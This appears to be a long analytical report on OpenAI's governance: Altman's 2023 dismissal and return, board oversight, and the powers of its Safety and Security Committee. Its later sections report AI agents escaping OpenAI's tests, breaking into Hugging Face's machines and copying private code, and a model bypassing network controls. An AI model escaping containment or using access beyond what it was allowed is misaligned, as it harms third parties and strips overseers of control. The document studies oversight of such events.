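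Murati's complaint almost certainly concerns GPT-4 Turbo, not the release in India. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder, chief scientist and a director, had described the same dispute over Kwon's opinion in a memo to the board. When questioning him about that part of the memo, OpenAI's lawyer called it "the Turbo matter". Microsoft went ahead with the release in India without a review, while OpenAI's chief executive allegedly gave a false reason for avoiding a review of GPT-4 Turbo.

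Sutskever, a co-founder with a seat on the board, wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He said the independent directors had asked him to write it, and that he sent it only to them, in an email designed to disappear. He did not feel safe raising the matter openly, and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

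Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had checked little of what she told him and had not spoken to Kwon. He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had opposed a review, although he had thought he knew at the time. He told OpenAI's lawyer that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He had suggested other people the directors might talk to, but did not know whether they had.

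An internal auditor could have checked the Deployment Safety Board's records and asked Kwon what he had said. That would probably have settled the question about GPT-4 Turbo, but not the directors' wider doubts about Altman. Schuett, writing when fewer details were public, thought it difficult to tell what, if anything, an internal audit team would have changed at OpenAI.

Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the nonprofit's control over the company depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Those doubts were about candour in general, but Toner said Altman had not given the board full and candid information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products. She was not surprised to have heard nothing about ChatGPT before its release, because she was used to the board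 not being well informed. Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

The directors did hear about some sensitive matters. When OpenAI considered buying energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, the board learned of their interests and neither man voted. Zilis thought the deal was a strange bet on unproven technology, but she had the facts she needed to object. Companies commonly require executives to declare conflicts of interest. The directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, which a rule requiring executives to notify the board before launching a product could have prevented.

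### OpenAI's replies and the verdict

In 2024, OpenAI's newer directors responded to the complaint that nobody had told the board about the launch of ChatGPT. They said the company had released it as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. By that account the launch was too minor to need the board's attention, and few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular. This is a reasonable defence of the decision to launch, but it does not explain why nobody told the directors.

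Altman held that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review. He may have believed this because it was an update of a model already on sale. Murati's narrower allegation was that he had misreported the lawyers' opinion, which could be true even if the model was safe. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed the allegation was true and offered no evidence for it.

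OpenAI's lawyers argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Their questions to Sutskever showed how much of his memo relied on one colleague's word. Toner testified that the board had worried mainly about Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors, not the safety of ChatGPT, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Murati gave the evidence most damaging to Altman, but she had wanted him back after the board dismissed him.

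In May 2026 the jury found against Musk because he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati or the board, or whether GPT-4 Turbo should have had a review. A verdict on the merits might not have settled those questions either, because Musk's case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose and the money he had given. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said in her closing argument that no evidence showed Musk had attached conditions to his donations or that OpenAI's leaders had promised to keep the business a nonprofit. The directors' complaints came into the trial mostly as evidence about Altman's credibility.

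## Whether a board can dismiss a founder: OpenAI in November 2023

A chief executive who withholds information or ignores a limit has little to fear unless the board can dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder without voting control, in November 2023. They had the legal power to do it, but within five days he had his job back and most of them had agreed to leave the board.

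### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company, and Brockman chaired the board. The other three were independent and held no shares in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

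The board voted on November 16, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. All the directors except Altman and Brockman backed the dismissal. The three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote because three out of six is not a majority.

Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had waited until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several others left in quick succession. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least at one point he supported the idea. If a friend of Altman's had replaced her, the board would no longer have had a majority for dismissing him.

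In its statement of November 17, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his seat on the board but was supposed to stay on as an employee.

The directors gave more detail at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said that senior managers had complained about Altman and that his behaviour had led to repeated crises. The directors had also been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said he did not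 profit from it and told the jury he considered himself honest.

New Yorker journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people for a 2026 article on Altman. They said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they found an accumulation of small episodes but no single decisive one. Such a case is hard to explain in a press release because each episode looks minor by itself.

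### Five days

According to Brockman, Murati was the only manager who knew about the dismissal in advance. Brockman resigned the day it happened, a Friday. By that evening three more people were leaving, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research (SiliconANGLE's *AI coup*, 2023). Altman went home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", spending more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to New Yorker passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying there had been "an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra).

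By Saturday the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and staff, wanted Altman and Brockman back (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about it. He strongly opposed the idea, while the other directors were more open to it. Anthropic saw practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

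The board was also arguing with OpenAI's executives. At one meeting, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Toner later complained that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

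On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, and she went back to her old post. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI laboratory. The same day more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless every director resigned and the two men returned (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). Fan and Nguyen put the count at nearly 670 of 700. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them.

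Murati's name was first on the list. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The other three directors could still outvote him, so the board kept its full legal power, but almost none of the staff were willing to work under it.

OpenAI announced a settlement late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, joined as chair alongside Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told staff afterwards that the company had not lost a single employee (OpenAI).

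The directors did win some concessions. The letter had called for all of them to resign, but one stayed. Altman also had to accept a review of what had happened, and he was off the board while it took place.

### Why people signed

Testimony from 2025 and 2026 shows that not everyone who signed did so out of trust in Altman. Murati wanted him to stay despite her complaints about him, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times). She also pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever said he signed to try to save the company from destruction.

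According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed because she expected that the staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. After Altman returned, she worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than their predecessors.

Other employees were loyal to the founders. Brockman and the three researchers decided to leave before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. The letter does not show how many of the 700 admired Altman, how many feared for the company and how many did not want to be left behind.

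### The review by WilmerHale

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. It published only a six-paragraph summary of the report.

WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they were concerned about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that their public statement had described their reasons accurately, but that they had acted hastily, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that they had the discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

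Both sides can cite that last finding. Boards are rarely *obliged* to dismiss a chief executive, and they often replace ones who have done nothing wrong. Outsiders cannot tell from the summary which of the allegations about Altman's honesty WilmerHale thought were true, so they cannot judge whether the old directors were right to distrust him. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the settlement that reinstated Altman. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but a finding that the dismissal was justified would have been awkward for them.

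The directors doubted the reports they relied on for safety oversight, but they had not concluded that a particular model was dangerous.

### The threat as a sequence of moves

A dismissal like Altman's involves up to three moves:

1. The board dismisses the chief executive or leaves him in place.
2. If it dismisses him, the staff and investors accept the decision or threaten to leave.
3. If they threaten to leave, the board takes him back or holds out to see whether they meant it.

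Suppose the directors rate the company's value to its mission at 10 if a trusted successor takes over and the staff stay. They rate it at 6 if they keep the chief executive, 5 if they dismiss him and then have to reinstate him, and 1 if the staff walk out. If the probability of a walkout is q, refusing to reinstate him has an expected value of 10 − 9q.

A board that puts the probability of a walkout, q, at 10% expects a payoff of 9.1 from dismissing the founder, so it goes ahead. If a staff letter then raises q to 90%, the expected payoff from holding out falls to 1.9, and the board does better to give in and accept 5. It ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. OpenAI's directors seem to have underestimated the risk in this way. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and WilmerHale found that the board had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise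 the company.

A board with better foresight would not dismiss the chief executive unless q was below 44%. At 44% or above, his job would be safe without anyone making a threat, and if he knew this, he would have less reason to answer the board's questions or respect its limits. The board's formal authority can therefore fail without a crisis that outsiders could see.

In these terms, Toner's remark about destroying the company was a claim that an empty OpenAI was worth much more than 1. If the directors had valued it at 6, holding out would have been worth 6.4 even with q at 90%, and they should have refused to give in. But a value that high makes sense only if closing OpenAI would have stopped the work that worried them. With Microsoft's offer open, most of the same researchers could have continued under Altman at a company the nonprofit did not control, and the directors would have lost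 OpenAI without making anyone safer.

### Would the staff really have left?

It is unknown whether the signatories would have carried out their threat to leave, because the board gave in first. Altman later argued that the threat was remarkable because leaving "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many employees was most of their wealth (Fortune, 2024). On that view, the signatories were ready to make a large sacrifice.

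However, their shares also gave them a reason to sign. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman (Fortune, 2023). Employees who signed would keep their jobs and the chance to sell if Altman returned, and would have to give something up only if the board refused.

Each person's decision also depended on everyone else's. Suppose an employee has shares worth $1 million if OpenAI survives. If most of her colleagues stay, leaving costs her $1 million. If most of them leave, the shares are worth almost nothing whether she goes or not, and a job at Microsoft looks better than staying at a company with few employees left. One employee's threat to quit would have been hard to believe. By signing together, employees showed one another that most of their colleagues might go, which made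 it safer for each of them to go too.

### What went wrong for the board

Poor preparation is the best-supported explanation. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that nobody had warned him and that he could not get a clear reason from the directors afterwards. He called it "amateur city" (Courthouse News Service, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on a 2024 interview with Toner, argues that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak. They therefore had time to consult lawyers, collect statements from the executives who had complained and plan for Altman to fight back.

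The directors had reason to keep the decision secret, because anyone else they consulted might have warned Altman, who had allies to call on. But on the first day they needed the support of the people they had not told, including Nadella and nearly all of the managers. They did tell Murati, and she still turned against the decision. A better explanation might have kept her support, but the directors had checked little of the evidence, so they may not have had one they could defend.

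Microsoft's offer probably did the most to make a walkout believable. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella wanted to keep them from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk. That concern suggests that OpenAI's researchers would have had other offers without Microsoft's, although perhaps not one for the entire staff.

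The offer cannot be the whole explanation, because the board was reportedly already seeking Altman's return two days before Microsoft announced it. Altman's personal standing mattered from the first evening, when senior people left before there was a letter. That standing also let him present the choice as his return or the end of the company. Toner said in the 2024 interview that employees backed him because they thought those were the only two options.

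These causes reinforced one another. A well-prepared board might have kept Murati and persuaded Microsoft to wait, and without a ready employer and a leader to follow, many employees would probably have stayed. But the employees' wealth would still have depended on a company that investors associated with Altman. With better preparation, the directors might have gained a few weeks and a better settlement, but it is less clear that they could have kept a new chief executive.

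### Whether the directors should have tried

Some critics think the directors should not have dismissed Altman, and Sutskever's memo was indeed largely second-hand. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see the episode as overreach by directors who did not answer to investors. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises their argument.

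Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, an independent board continued to protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Several American state pension funds sold their Unilever investments in protest, and Unilever later transferred the rights to someone who could keep selling the ice cream there. Investors lost money and the board did not get what it wanted. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors also put investors' money at risk and weakened the safety mission, since most of them lost their seats and several prominent safety researchers later left.

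The comparison describes the result fairly, but it does not show that keeping Altman would have been better for safety. If he was misleading the board, its oversight was already weak, and dismissal was the remedy the law provided. The directors may have erred by dismissing him before they had the evidence and allies to make the dismissal last. An investigation like WilmerHale's before the vote could have settled some of the disputed facts, though Altman would almost certainly have found out about it.

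Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson, arguing in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" had shown that companies under pressure to make profits also need outside regulation (Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, 2024). In their view, the public should not have to rely on a few directors prevailing over a popular founder.

### What could happen again

Several features of the case were specific to OpenAI in 2023. The board was small, and one director's change of mind split the four who had voted for the dismissal. A large share sale was about to close, and one investor was able and willing to hire the whole company. The directors gave almost no reasons in public and lost the support of the successor they had chosen within a weekend.

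Other AI companies share these conditions. Their researchers are scarce, can find work quickly, and hold much of their wealth in shares that could fall if a well-known founder left. Investors who pay for computing power can put pressure on a board without a vote on it. Any board would also have to choose between keeping a dismissal secret and preparing for it. Employees of a listed company would not depend on one pending share sale, but everyone would see any fall in the share price within minutes.

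Directors can prepare for some of this before they distrust anyone. They can agree on a successor, get to know the senior staff and main investors, and arrange for someone independent to investigate complaints about the chief executive. They can also use smaller sanctions, such as delaying a model by a month. Few employees would give up their shares over that, so a threat to quit would be much less credible than it would be if the board dismissed a founder.

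## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can postpone a launch, which is a much smaller step than dismissing a founder. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain found no public details of when or why the committee made these requests.

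### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI created the committee on May 28, 2024, as it began training a new model. Sam Altman led it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five employees who ran research, safety or security teams were also members (SD Times' *OpenAI forms new Safety and Security Committee*). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI forms safety committee and starts building next AI model*). Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on how well he and his managers handled risk.

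That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 OpenAI accepted the committee's recommendation to make the committee independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman and the employees were no longer members. The company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and the committee, "along with the full board", would oversee launches and could delay them. The wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch alone or needed the rest of the board, which included Altman.

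The committee's current position dates from the October 2025 reorganisation, which left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the reorganisation, but both agreed not to, on conditions they had negotiated with the company.

### California's conditions

Clauses 8 to 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out most of the committee's powers.

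Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' returns or any other interest. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance its mission with shareholders' returns.

In the running example, the ideal is to release only models with less than a 5% risk. Suppose 40% of the gain from a release is profit and the rest is benefit to users. Directors who aren't allowed to count the profit should release only models with less than a 3% risk. However, a director could argue that profit serves the mission because it pays for safety research, and this would be hard to disprove. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue. A launch date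 is both a commercial and a safety matter, and if the directors treat it as commercial, they can consider profit again.

Clause 9 keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and gives it oversight of safety practices in developing and deploying models. It also requires the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That right looks stronger than the committee's power under the Preparedness Framework to reverse management's decisions.

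But the right has to be "consistent with current practice" from before the restructuring, and OpenAI had described that practice as a power to delay. An effective approval right might therefore amount to a chance to object. Kolter's testimony is ambiguous. He mentioned a "final review", so the committee apparently reviews models before launch, but it would not need to request a delay if its consent were necessary. The contract would settle the question, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026, though it had to give it to the attorney general.

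Clause 10 requires the safety committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and bars him from sitting on the company's. The chair, Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees but cannot vote. He receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about AI safety. He therefore owes no duty to the company's shareholders but can still follow its business. However, he is entitled only to what those directors receive, so if executives tell them nothing about an incident, clause 10 does not require anyone to tell him.

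Clause 11 confirms that the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is valuable because executives write the thresholds and their staff measure models against them. The committee could stop a model because it distrusts the test or because no threshold covers the danger.

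The nonprofit must also notify the attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. The committee's powers come from a written resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024. OpenAI has not published that resolution either, so outsiders do not know how many members must agree to stop a model's release.

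Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

### Delaware's conditions

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so that state's attorney general also supervises it. OpenAI at first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped the idea after both attorneys general intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

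Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained much the same terms as California. Directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The safety committee stays with the nonprofit, can halt a release, and has a chair who is not one of the company's directors. Jennings's office also secured advance notice of significant governance changes. Having two states involved matters mainly for enforcement, since OpenAI would have to satisfy both to loosen a condition.

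Both states also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter, the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Without that condition, he could have remained the only such director indefinitely.

### Nine directors on two boards

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted ten directors on the nonprofit Foundation's board. Nine of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If a dispute between Kolter's committee and the company went to the Foundation's full board, nearly everyone deciding it would be a company director, including Altman, the chief executive whose decision was in question. The same directors could also vote to narrow the committee's authority, after giving the attorney general advance notice.

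Not For Private Gain also found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. These ties give several directors a reason to want new models released on time. Directors with such ties can still act independently, as D'Angelo did when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, when Quora was already his main business.

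The overlap has advantages. Directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans and hear its executives argue, and a nonprofit board of strangers might understand less. Adams and Ferreira's work on friendly boards suggests that executives would also tell strangers less. The drawback is that the same person has to weigh shareholders' returns when the board discusses prices and ignore them when it discusses a launch. California addresses this in clause 21 with annual training on the two sets of duties, given by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. Training can teach directors the rule, but it will not help much if they sincerely believe that what is good for OpenAI is good for humanity.

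### Who works for the committee

The committee's members are part-time, and reading the evidence on a single advanced model could take a specialist weeks. Clause 13 of California's agreement ought to help, because it requires the company to provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the employees, research and access to models that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

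Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had used this right to give the committee a staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. They worked mainly on grants, as one of Elon Musk's lawyers pointed out to the jury that spring (Bloomberg Government). Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have been thinking of the committee.

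The Foundation can afford to hire its own analysts. Its stake in the company is worth nearly $200 billion, and in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten analysts at $1 million each would cost 1% of that $1 billion. They would also be more independent than employees on loan from the company, who would presumably expect to return to it.

Because the committee has no staff of its own, it depends on briefings from the executives whose decisions it reviews and on its contacts with the safety teams. Kolter's evidence shows that it questions what it hears. He said that, besides making the two formal requests, the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. This may be the committee's most useful habit, and Aghion and Tirole's analysis recommends it when a project could be disastrous.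 But directors can ask only about dangers they have thought of or been told about.

### Whether its power reaches training

A model can do harm before its release. Suppose a model carries a 2% risk of a serious accident during training and internal testing, and a 3% risk after launch. A committee with power only over launches could not reduce the 2% risk, even if it judged every launch perfectly.

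Clauses 9 and 11 leave it unclear whether the committee can order the company to stop a training run. Clause 9 covers "model development", which must include training. But Clause 11 mentions only releases by name, and its phrase "up to and including" could mean that halting a release is the committee's strongest measure, in which case it could not stop a training run. The unpublished contract may give it more power.

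OpenAI's rules focus on release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "high" capabilities. It also requires them during development, but only for models at the next level, "critical".

OpenAI has since extended its checks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, use by employees and use by customers, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The conclusions of these reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the committee. The word "may" seems to let management choose which conclusions the group sees, and the description does not require the committee's consent before a model is used inside the company.

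### New managers for the safety teams

The people who supply the committee's information changed repeatedly in 2026. In March, Altman reportedly gave up direct control of the safety and security teams. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, announced in July that he was leaving, and by August Saachi Jain had replaced him. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, spoke for the company when it tightened its rules that month.

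Altman's withdrawal gives him less say over what the safety teams write, which may make their reports to the committee franker. But he still decides on releases, and at least one more manager now sits between him and the people who run the tests. In the earlier example, adding a fifth person to the chain lowers the share of worrying results that reach the board from 41% to 33%. The committee can avoid this loss by talking to the teams directly, as OpenAI said in 2024 that it would.

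In August, the Financial Times reported a second change, saying that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The company described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI then denied having disbanded the team. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

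In both accounts, different senior people now look after different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team still had the whole picture, though Jain or the Safety Advisory Group might be able to assemble it. The committee needs somebody to do so because some dangers fall within more than one person's area. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, took hacking skill and involved AI agents that cooperated without permission, so a specialist in only one of those subjects might have missed part of the problem.

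Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three more people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

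Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In their letter, they denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which the company had let her access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. The three had also heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but nobody had put that accusation to them.

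OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking up about safety. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included giving outside evaluators the continuing access that Altman had promised on September 12 (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, since the only detailed account comes from the people who lost their jobs. Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking up if they do not know what the offence was. Balesni had been discussing his work with board members as well as executives. A committee without a staff needs employees who will talk to board members, but management can dismiss those employees.

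### Paul Christiano's seat

OpenAI added Paul Christiano, who had worked at the company from 2017 to 2021, to the committee in September. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he sits on the nonprofit's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's. He seems to be the second nonprofit-only director that California and Delaware had required by late October. California's clause says "current" director, which a strict reader might take to mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's clause omits the word.

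In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He called these figures subjective. He reasoned that AI may soon automate AI research, greatly speeding up progress, and that current training rewards AI agents for results in ways that could lead them to seek power and hide what they do. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

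Such a director will probably want stronger evidence than most directors would before agreeing to a launch, and he is well placed to understand the evidence he gets. If the committee used to fully understand one proposal in ten and now understands two, its own judgement decides the outcome twice as often. He still has only one vote and is as short of staff as his colleagues.

Christiano also wrote that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee would be hard to judge this way because it publishes so little about its decisions.

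### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July attack is the best available test of the committee. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The committee's clearest power, stopping a release, could not have helped because no launch was pending.

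OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. By May 26, models under test had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed, according to the company's account, reported by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

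| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI has disclosed about the committee |
|---|---|---|
| By May 26 | Models under test reach the internet, and a team notices | Nothing |
| June 27 | Responders link suspicious activity to a test but advise that it can continue | Nothing |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume, three days after AI agents crashed a server | Nothing |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI detects the attack, tells Hugging Face and announces it | The committee oversees the review |
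| August | OpenAI pauses some training and begins to rewrite its safety framework | No order by the committee |
| September 20 | Another model in training gets limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses work on its strongest models for 11 days | No order by the committee |

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". A spokesperson repeated this three days later (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The committee must therefore have known about the incident by about July 21, eight weeks after a team first saw models on the internet. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew earlier.

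What needs fixing depends on when the committee learned of the escapes. If nobody told it until July, the reporting was at fault, and a rule that staff must report every escape to Kolter within a day or two might have helped. If the committee heard in May or June and let the tests continue, the fault was in its judgement, and more reports would not have changed that. Perhaps no executive understood the warnings well enough to pass them on. In that case, a reporting rule would work only if it covered a defined type of event, such as any unauthorised connection to the internet, whether or not anyone recognised its importance.

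The investigations were poorly designed to answer this. OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the escape in May, the advice of June 27 and the server crash on July 4, the events an overseer would most want to ask about. The two organisations' 91-page analysis focused on how the AI agents worked together. OpenAI's own 37-page report goes back to May, but its chapters cover security, alignment and incident response, and none is about the board. If the committee was overseeing the review closely, it presumably accepted these limits.

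### What the committee ordered

After the attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned run on hold (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Glaese said that staff could not proceed with affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). When a model in training bypassed its network controls on September 20, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November statement. That month OpenAI also disclosed that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time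 to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI has presented all of these as the company's own decisions, though the committee may have pressed for some of them in private. Executives who expect a refusal often act before they get one, so an effective committee might issue very few orders. But the executives also had their own reasons to be careful, including public embarrassment and the prospect of legal action such as the lawsuit California brought in November. The public evidence is equally consistent with a strong committee and a passive one.

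David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned in the autumn, thought the company tended to fix problems only after they appeared (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). For example, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after the attack and after concluding that its next model might have reached the critical level for hacking (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The company said the attack was not the only reason. In 2024 it promised that the committee would approve its safety framework for launches, so the rewrite should show whether the directors still approve the rules or are only told about them.

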